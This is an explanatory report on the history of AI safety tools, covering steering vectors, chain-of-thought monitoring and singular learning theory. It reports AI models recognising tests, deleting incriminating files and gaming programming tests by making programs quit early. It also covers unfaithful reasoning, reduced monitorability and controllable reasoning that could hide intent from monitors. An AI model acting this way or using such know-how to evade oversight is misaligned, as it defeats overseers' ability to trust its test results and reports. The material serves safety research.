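The most consequential use of steering so far has been to check whether a model's good behavior in tests could be trusted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran it through 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

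A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so, and discarding only the runs in which it mentions a test would miss those cases. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself, according to its *System Card* (2025). The researchers made four vectors from pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt said the model was being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other said it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers took ten more vectors from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then steered the model away from each vector in turn.

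Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most produced misconduct in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios, and the worst produced it in 8 to 9 per cent. The researchers also steered with ten random dictionary entries at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misconduct, so the effect wasn't simply the result of disrupting the model.

Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of these scenarios without any steering. So on this set, the newer model's recognition of the test could explain most of its apparent improvement. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, however, steering raised misconduct from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for the older model. In scenarios about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero.

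These figures are rough. Taking the worst of 14 vectors exaggerates the effect, while any recognition that survived the steering would understate it. The vectors might also have weakened the model's ethical reasoning. Anthropic thinks this less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. But the researchers noticed that in one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the written deliberation that usually comes before misconduct, and they suggest that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

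Neel Nanda calls the subtraction an "incredibly stupid" method in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, but considers the work really impactful. His Google DeepMind team has cited this result against sparse autoencoders, but the full results are less one-sided. In a second experiment with longer conversations, one prompt-pair vector and one dictionary entry, for fake or suspicious content, each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that entry because it grew stronger during training, which was part of why they investigated.

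Anthropic has repeated the check on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and limited effects on other tests (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, though Anthropic has seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Prompting is usually better

Anyone who wants a model to behave differently can also just ask it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using Google's open Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights. A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

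score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsensical text. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method could detect a concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
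| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by training | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of averages was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but a poor one for producing it, which suggests that persona vectors are more reliable for monitoring a model than for controlling it. At producing concepts, prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of averages scored about 0.24 on both.

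Research in 2026 has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, but steering still trails. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled dictionary entries more carefully and got close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, but LoRA was well behind prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) proposes a better way to train steering vectors and still uses prompting as the method to beat. The 2023 methods remain standard enough that *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering, includes contrastive activation addition and a probe-based method like Li and colleagues'. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why steering fails for some behaviours. It reports that a vector works better when the two sets of activations are well separated along the line between their averages.

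AxBench tests whether a method can put a named concept into a reply, which people can easily request in words. But in the check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an instruction to treat a scenario as real might have made the model more suspicious, because the model would have read the instruction too. A method that bypasses the prompt can therefore be more useful for such a check than a good prompt, even if the method is clumsy.

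### The same method for different purposes

Li and colleagues' paper appeared 13 months after Subramani and colleagues' 2022 paper. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from Subramani's paper, and Li and colleagues cite both that paper and an early post by Turner's group. But Turner's group says Li's method was developed independently. Both groups also name a predecessor, a 2019 system that used a classifier to push a model's activations towards a chosen kind of text.

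It is hard to sort these researchers into safety and non-safety groups by their stated aims. Turner's group included people from safety organisations, but their paper is mainly about drawing out abilities that prompts miss, and they tested their method on sentiment and toxicity. Li's group, at Harvard and partly funded by the US National Science Foundation, wanted models to give truthful answers, which any company selling a chatbot would also want. Zou's and Panickssery's groups had clearer safety aims.

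The method would therefore almost certainly have appeared without safety researchers. They adopted it quickly, and the main technical change, subtracting activations directly, made it simpler. They contributed more by choosing what to steer. A business has good reasons to make its chatbot more truthful or less toxic, but much less reason to try to make its own model misbehave in order to investigate a perfect score on a safety test.

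## Reading a model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that findings become useful for safety only when safety researchers adapt them. Machine learning researchers got models to write out their reasoning because it raised test scores. Anyone who wanted to know what a model was considering could then read that reasoning. Safety researchers needed new training data for probes and a great deal of computing power for dictionaries, but they needed almost nothing extra to use chains of thought.

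### Showing the working

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 48 and 37, for example, a model would write that 8 plus 7 is 15, put down the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens. Models trained this way evaluated 51 per cent of polynomials correctly, compared with 32 per cent for models trained to answer directly.

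Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon found that very large models could do this without special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model copied the format. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 57 per cent of a set of school maths problems this way, compared with 18 per cent when the examples gave only the answers.

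Writing out its reasoning helps a transformer solve problems because it has a fixed number of layers. A model with 100 layers can perform at most about 100 sequential steps before it must produce a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can feed that result back in at the first layer and continue, so 50 tokens of reasoning allow up to about 5,000 steps. On a hard enough problem, the model has to write down some of its intermediate results.

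Reinforcement learning then made long written reasoning standard. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 learned largely from rewards for correct answers, and longer reasoning earned more reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such models as learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A model doesn't need readable reasoning to answer correctly. The reasoning probably stayed readable because the models had first learned to write from human text.

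Models still write out their reasoning mainly because it improves their performance, according to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests how well one model can check another's reasoning about physics. Wei and colleagues, who made the original finding, also wrote that a chain of thought can suggest how a model might have reached its answer and help people find where it went wrong. Safety researchers later made use of this property.

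### From a window to a method of oversight

In August 2022, seven months after Wei and colleagues' paper, Tamera Lanham's post *Externalized reasoning oversight* proposed using written reasoning for oversight. Developers would have a model think out loud, check the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking, and reject any reasoning they disapproved of. This could catch a bad plan before the model acted on it. Lanham saw that the proposal depended on the written reasoning producing the answer. If the model reached its answer some other way and wrote a respectable justification, the overseer would not be checking the reasoning behind the answer.

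Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when its actions are ambiguous. Suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It may lack the abilities, or it may be underperforming on purpose, and the wrong answers look the same either way. OpenAI gives this as a case where the chain of thought could help show which is true. The reasoning is less needed for destructive actions such as deleting data, which are often clear evidence of misbehavior by themselves.

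### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. In 2023 two groups showed that it often didn't.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, and only one mentioned it.

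Lanham, by then at Anthropic, led the other study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Her team cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the missing or altered part. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less.

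Both studies used models that wrote short reasoning because a prompt asked for it, so their figures are weak evidence about current systems. The tests are still in use, though, and OpenAI uses one similar to Turpin's. It works as follows (the numbers in this example are invented).

1. Ask a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times and count the answers. Suppose it chooses C ten times.
2. Add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a colleague favours C, and ask another 100 times. Suppose it now chooses C 70 times.
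3. Give a second model, the monitor, the prompt and the written reasoning from each of those 70 runs. Ask it whether the hint influenced the answer.
4. Compare the monitor's verdicts with the size of the effect. About ten of the 70 answers would probably have been C anyway, so the hint accounts for about 60. If the monitor finds signs of influence in only 15, then in at least 45 or so cases the hint changed the answer and the monitor couldn't tell from the reasoning.

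The test needs a hint with a clear effect, because nobody can tell which ten answers would have been C without it. OpenAI leaves out results when fewer than 10 per cent of the cases show a detectable effect. A low score can also reflect a poor monitor, so somebody has to read a sample of the reasoning before blaming the model that wrote it.

The test is also rather severe, because following a hint takes no calculation, so the model has no need to write about it. But a model that has to plan a complicated theft of data may be unable to work out the plan without writing some of it down.

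### Catching cheats

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that monitoring could work on a problem the company already had. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model had found ways to pass the automatic tests without writing the required program, for example by making the program quit before the tests could fail. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for such cheating. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of cases of the two most common tricks when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only the model's actions and outputs.

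Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, which gave developers a reason to avoid applying such pressure. Anthropic noted in December 2025 that, with Claude Opus 4.5, it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

In July 2025, researchers from several organisations jointly appealed to preserve the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this ability an opportunity for AI safety that might be fragile. They acknowledged that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and recommended using them alongside other safety methods. They also asked the leading developers to consider how their development decisions would affect monitorability. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, co-author of the 2016 paper on linear probes, and Mark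 Chen, OpenAI's head of research.

### Measuring monitorability

Developers can only take account of a property they can measure. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The model's written reasoning doesn't have to describe every step faithfully. For example, if it reveals a plan to fake a test result, a monitor can catch the plan even if the rest of the reasoning is muddled.

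In 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tests for this. The hint test is one type. In a second, a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In a third, the monitor predicts something researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The researchers vary what they give the monitor, from only the reasoning or only the actions to everything together.

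They summarise the results with a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears nothing, so it scores 0.

On these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor.

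Controllability is a separate measure of how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. The CoT-Control test set pairs ordinary benchmark questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower-case letters or to avoid certain relevant words. A high score is a bad sign for overseers, because a model that can control its written reasoning might also be able to leave out what they need to see. In March 2026 all the leading models scored low, and OpenAI announced the result under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

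### GPT-6 Astra

But six months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its system card reported that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty and left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length from the two models, much of the gap closed, though it remained on some tests. In one set of health questions, information added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra was more likely to describe the same kind of workaround as a normal way to organise code. This makes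 the monitor's job harder, though OpenAI doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Controllability rose far more sharply. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared passages of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered correctly.

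That example also shows the third change, which is that Astra can do more without any relevant written reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK institute in which the model must answer at once. The results suggest that its time horizon without reasoning (the length of task it can manage, measured by how long a person would need) may have grown about tenfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more without writing its reasoning down.

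In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol did, and its actions alone were easier to monitor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. But a monitor that reads everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol overall, and good results on behaviour tests are harder to trust when the reasoning behind them is missing.

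### Why the benefit is shrinking

Some of the causes are ordinary technical progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what increases controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning. One factor is lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model before it is trained to hold conversations or reason at length.

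Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its average loss is ln 8, or 2.08, and its perplexity is 8. If the probability rises to one in seven, the perplexity falls to 7. Initial training is designed to lower perplexity, so developers can't avoid the effect by dropping an optional technique.

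Changes to a model's design can have the same effect. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Four passes through 100 layers allow about 400 sequential steps instead of 100, and none of the extra steps appears in writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (Draganover, 2026) cites a news report that Astra has this kind of design. The post asks all the leading companies to publish how their models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

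Controllability can also rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models have written. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning. OpenAI also doesn't think the model's design explains the difference from earlier models, and was still looking for the cause when it published the system card.

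The company's November study calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The UK institute has reached a similar view from its own pre-release tests. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

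### Trying to keep it

Developers may be able to train some of the lost information back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

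Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about which it will give. Reading the model's reasoning removes the whole bit if the reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming, and none of it if the model writes the same vague paragraph before either answer. The method doesn't need labelled examples of bad behaviour or a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor.

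The researchers tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including one whose earlier training had shortened its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. On models whose reasoning had not become less monitorable, this training helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

Reasoning can still predict an answer perfectly without revealing what caused it. Suppose a model follows a colleague's hint to answer C, then writes a fluent case for C without mentioning the hint. By this measure the reasoning is fully informative, because a reader could predict the answer from it, yet it would fail the hint test. The method looks more promising for catching empty or vague reasoning, which is most of what went wrong with Astra, than for catching the independent-looking arguments in the health questions.

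OpenAI is also looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability and for alternatives, including monitors that read activations. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### The part that safety researchers played

Models would have produced readable reasoning even if no one had cared about safety. Companies probably would have built simple monitors too, because a programming assistant that fakes its test results is a bad product, and the fix is to have another model read what the assistant wrote. Readable reasoning needed very little of the reworking that turned linear probes into misuse monitors, and companies scaled it up for their own reasons.

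Safety researchers noticed that a model's written reasoning could help people see how it reached its answers, then measured this benefit and tried to protect it. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned the benefit, but Lanham made it the basis of a plan for oversight and tested the plan's assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Without the later measures, Astra might have looked like a simple improvement, since it wrote less and answered better. Companies have a commercial reason to welcome shorter reasoning, because customers pay for reasoning tokens and wait while the model produces them.

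So protection is the part least likely to have happened anyway, and it may still fail. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It released Astra even after measuring the decline, because the model behaved better in other tests.

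## Singular learning theory and the study of how models develop

Safety researchers and funders took up singular learning theory before it had produced any safety tool. Three years later, it has produced one practical result on a fairly large model, and no leading developer appears to use it.

### Watanabe's question

A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during fitting, such as a neural network's weights. Classical statistics penalises a model for each parameter, because a model with too many can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse illustrates why neural networks are puzzling. If you fit a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points, you should expect it to predict new points very badly. But a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000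 pictures of handwritten digits, recognises new digits well, and adding parameters usually improves it further.

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models whose parameters are partly redundant. For example, if a model uses two parameters, u and v, only through their sum, then raising u by 1 and lowering v by 1 doesn't change its output, so it effectively has only one parameter. Models with this redundancy are called singular, and neural networks have a lot of it.

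The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives every possible setting of the parameters a probability and updates those probabilities as data arrives. The probability that a region of settings ends up with depends on its free energy, and lower free energy means more probability. The leading terms are

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss at the best setting in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. The term nL penalises a poor fit, and λ ln n penalises complexity. In an ordinary model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ is d/2, which gives the classical penalty. Redundancy makes λ smaller.

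The learning coefficient measures how quickly good settings become scarce as you demand a lower loss. If V is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then in the simplest case, for small ε,

V ∝ ε^λ

In a model with one parameter, w, whose best value is 0, a loss of w² is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is proportional to ε^½, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near 0, the width is proportional to ε^¼ and λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the range is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. With 10,000 examples, ln n is about 9.21, so the penalty, λ ln n, is about 4.6 for w² and 2.3 for w⁴. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the penalty.

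Watanabe's answer to the puzzle is that λ determines the penalty, and λ can be small even when a model has a huge number of parameters.

The formula also predicts sudden changes. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a more elaborate one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 628, so the learner strongly favours the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, they are about 5,092 and 5,084, so it favours the elaborate one. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. A theory of such switches would interest anyone worried that an AI system might suddenly acquire a dangerous ability.

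But developers train neural networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning, adjusting a single set of weights step by step. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent will find.

### An agenda before a tool

Academics had started applying the theory to neural networks before the safety programme began. Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and colleagues argued in 2022 that older measures of complexity fail for neural networks because the networks are singular. Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, later gave up a tenured post to work on the theory for AI safety.

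The programme took shape within a few months of 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting in June and called the theory a promising approach to alignment. In July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying how structure forms inside a network during training. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described the aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. In October, Hoogland and others launched a research organisation, Timaeus, to pursue this. *Announcing Timaeus* promised "fundamental breakthroughs" in alignment from deep ideas in mathematics and the sciences.

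They knew the approach might not work. *Timaeus's First Four Months* (Hoogland, 2024) still listed among the main uncertainties whether the theory was useful in deep learning at all. Nobody knew whether its central quantities could be estimated for large enough networks.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Calculating λ exactly takes difficult algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have managed it for only a few kinds of model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to estimate it for a particular trained network. The researchers, from Timaeus and two Australian universities, adapted a method Watanabe published in 2013.

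They start from the trained weights and repeatedly nudge them at random. Two forces hold the weights back, one towards settings with a low loss and one towards the starting point. The program records the loss at each step and computes

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

If many nearby settings are about as good as the trained one, the loss hardly rises and λ is small. In the one-parameter example with 10,000 data points, n / ln n is about 1,086. The average loss would rise by about 0.00046 in the w² valley and 0.00023 in the w⁴ valley. Multiplying these by 1,086 gives λ values of about 1/2 and 1/4, as before.

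Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network whose exact λ is known, and found it accurate on networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also used it to compare training runs of an image-recognition network, whose true λ is unknown. Larger training steps and smaller batches of data led to lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new pictures. This difference couldn't have been seen in the loss on the training pictures, which fell to zero in most of the runs.

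### Stages of development

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) then estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and learned to solve simple numerical problems from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off, then looked for changes in each network during each stage. Lightspeed Grants and private individuals paid for part of the work.

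In its first 900 training steps, the language model learned to predict each token from the one before it. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases and had begun to use the positions of tokens. Between then and step 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. After reading "Harry Potter" once, a model with such a circuit can predict "Potter" when it next reads "Harry". The researchers found no significant change in the fifth and last stage.

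Hoogland and colleagues chose this type of model partly because other researchers had already found induction circuits in it. λ changed at roughly the same times as developments that people knew to look for, which is encouraging but does not show that it can warn of something unexpected. In some stages λ also fell, and the theory does not yet fully explain why. A later version of the method measures λ for one part of a network at a time. *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), an interview, discusses how Hoogland's team used this version to find a new circuit in language models, which is closer to what a monitor would have to do.

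*Timaeus in 2024* reported that Timaeus had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters and no longer seriously doubted that they were practical. An independent test on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, gives some reason to keep those doubts (Ji, Wang and Sun, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, 2026). With the usual settings, the random nudges moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the trained model's immediate surroundings. When the researchers kept the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the assumptions built into the sampling.

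Ji and colleagues therefore devised their own measurements. They first disabled components of the model to find which of the 144 helped it match brackets, then compared the results with the shape of the loss at 154 points in training. An older measure called the Fisher trace, which captures how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, changed along with the components' importance. The median correlation was 0.51, but most of it came from a trend shared by the whole model. A measure closer to λ gave more information about individual components, but it didn't track the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit. Developers would need a more reliable measure to observe a particular ability forming.

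### From training data to behaviour and back

Since 2025, much of the work has moved from watching a model develop to tracing its behaviour back to its training data. The main tool is the susceptibility, a term from physics for how a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. For a neural network, it estimates how some property would change if one kind of training example counted slightly more.

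Researchers sample slightly altered copies of the trained model, much as they do to estimate λ. For each copy they record the property and the loss on the training example, minus the average loss on all the training data. Then

susceptibility = −covariance(property, relative loss on the example)

Suppose the property is the loss on some test, and three copies have test losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their relative losses on a training example are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The copies that do better on the example also do better on the test, so the covariance is positive, at about 0.013. The susceptibility is −0.013, so giving the example more weight should reduce the test loss.

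*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method on a model with 3 million parameters and used it to separate groups of components whose functions researchers already knew. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) used the same kind of sampling to estimate the effect of individual training examples. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Hoogland (2025) found that an example's effect can change and even reverse during training, and that it peaks sharply as the model moves between stages. If this is right, an investigator who measures an example's influence only at the end of training could miss when it mattered.

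*Patterning* (2026) reversed the calculation. A developer chooses a change in the model, and the method calculates how much weight to give each training example to produce that change. The first demonstrations used small transformers and artificial tasks.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) was the first attempt to use this on a practical problem. The reward models used in RLHF tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers trained a reward model from Google's open 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 74,508 pairs of answers. They tested it on a benchmark that includes easy comparisons, where the correct answer is showier, and hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is showier. It got 87.6 per cent of the easy comparisons right but only 42.4 per cent of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

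They then calculated weights intended to make the model worse at the easy comparisons and better at the hard ones, and retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14 on the easy ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the model had come to rely less on style. Simply giving less weight to pairs with a longer preferred answer worked far worse.

The new weights also reduced accuracy on easy comparisons involving harmless questions that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. The researchers looked for training pairs that might be responsible and found 2,112 in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs little weight because the preferred answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the drop and preserved the improvement on hard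 comparisons.

That ability to find and fix the cause of a side effect is perhaps the best evidence so far that the work could help with safety. The improvement itself is less distinctive, since SteerRM, a method that uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining, had already gained up to 13.2 points on the same hard comparisons with a different reward model. Patterning took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips to calculate the susceptibilities, plus the retraining. Reusing the weights on other models avoids recalculating the susceptibilities. The weights worked about as well on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, but gained only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

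Wang and colleagues also used the same benchmark to calculate the weights and to measure success, and they consulted their main independent test when choosing settings. The changes in the weights were too large for the theory's approximation to be reliable. In their account, the theory gives the direction of the change, but only experiment shows that such a large change works.

### Skalse's criticism

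Skalse, who had attended the 2023 summit, came to think that people were exaggerating the theory's importance. He argued that how well a learner generalises to new data depends on which of the many solutions that fit the training data it is biased towards. That bias depends on how probable each parameter setting is before training, and on which function each setting produces. Watanabe's general theorems assume little about either, so in Skalse's view they can't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well.

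He illustrated this with a learner that fits polynomials using more parameters than it needs. Each coefficient is a product of parameters, with more parameters in the product for higher powers. Skalse argued that a complicated curve could then have more redundant parameter settings than a simple one, and hence a lower λ. The theory would hold for such a learner, but the learner would still favor the worse guess. Murfet wasn't sure that the example as first posted worked, but agreed that one could build a model with this property.

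Skalse's own explanation is that most random settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, and that training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data. Defenders of singular learning theory could add the assumption that a low λ goes with a simple function, which he thought was probably true of neural networks. But he argued that this assumption would supply the whole explanation and leave the theory with nothing to explain. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* replied that Skalse's account was very close to the definition of λ, since both concern how many settings lead to a good solution.

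Murfet's reply distinguished two questions. The first is how any model with so many redundant parameters can generalise, which he thought the theory had nearly answered, apart from some technical assumptions. The second is why neural networks actually generalise on the data people give them. He conceded that the theory was far from answering this, though it reduced part of the problem to explaining why networks trained on natural data have a low λ. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism.

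Murfet also accepted that some of the writing about the theory could mislead people. At the summit and elsewhere, he had met people who believed it had solved the second problem. At least some of the enthusiasm in 2023 therefore rested on a misunderstanding, which matters for judging the original bet. But Murfet said he valued the theory for what it might reveal about sudden changes and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it could probably help there. The safety programme aimed to understand these things, so the criticism does not undermine its main rationale.

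Other objections do bear on that rationale. The free energy formula becomes exact only with unlimited data, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that its errors could be enormous for large networks with realistic amounts of data. Another objection concerns the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Skalse didn't think this gap was important, because experiments had found the two quite similar. The commenter who defended λ thought the gap mattered much more than many people realised, since some networks memorise their training data even when a solution that generalises is available.

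### Intended uses and the test of success

Timaeus hoped to produce several safety tools in the near term. *Timaeus is hiring researchers and engineers* mentions measuring how easily someone could undo a model's safety training, measuring how vulnerable the model is to prompts designed to get round that training, and detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs). In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) described two broader uses, interpreting models after training and aligning them. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that still only 10 to 50 people work full-time on this and related research.

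In 2026 Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, along with Geoffrey Irving, who did early work on RLHF at OpenAI, to found Resolution, a larger non-profit for alignment theory. Wang and colleagues did their work on reward models there. In *Resolution fka Sequent*, the founders acknowledge that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected deep learning at the scale of the leading models. They think singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

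The original goal would be met if the theory helped warn a developer that a dangerous ability was forming in a large model, before ordinary tests revealed it and early enough to act. The warning would also have to be better than those from measures that need less compute, such as the Fisher trace. For the newer work on data to succeed, a developer would have to find the training examples behind a harmful behaviour and remove the behaviour by changing how much those examples count in training, more reliably than with existing ways of tracing influence. A tendency to give overly long answers is a good behaviour to practise on, because length is easy to measure.

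## What the six cases share and whether the tools would have come anyway

The six cases differ widely in how long the finding waited and how much work it needed.

| Case | First finding | Year | Original purpose | Years until safety use | Who translated it | What they changed | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Agents can learn a reward from people's comparisons | 2011 | Teaching agents without writing down a reward | 6 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | Neural networks replaced hand-written features; short clips replaced whole runs | Part of chatbot training, often with AI judges |
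| Linear probes | Simple classifiers can read a network's inner layers | 2016 | Understanding and diagnosing networks | 7 for truthfulness, 9 for monitoring | Apollo Research, LASR Labs, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Training labels; the way token scores combine | Detecting misuse |
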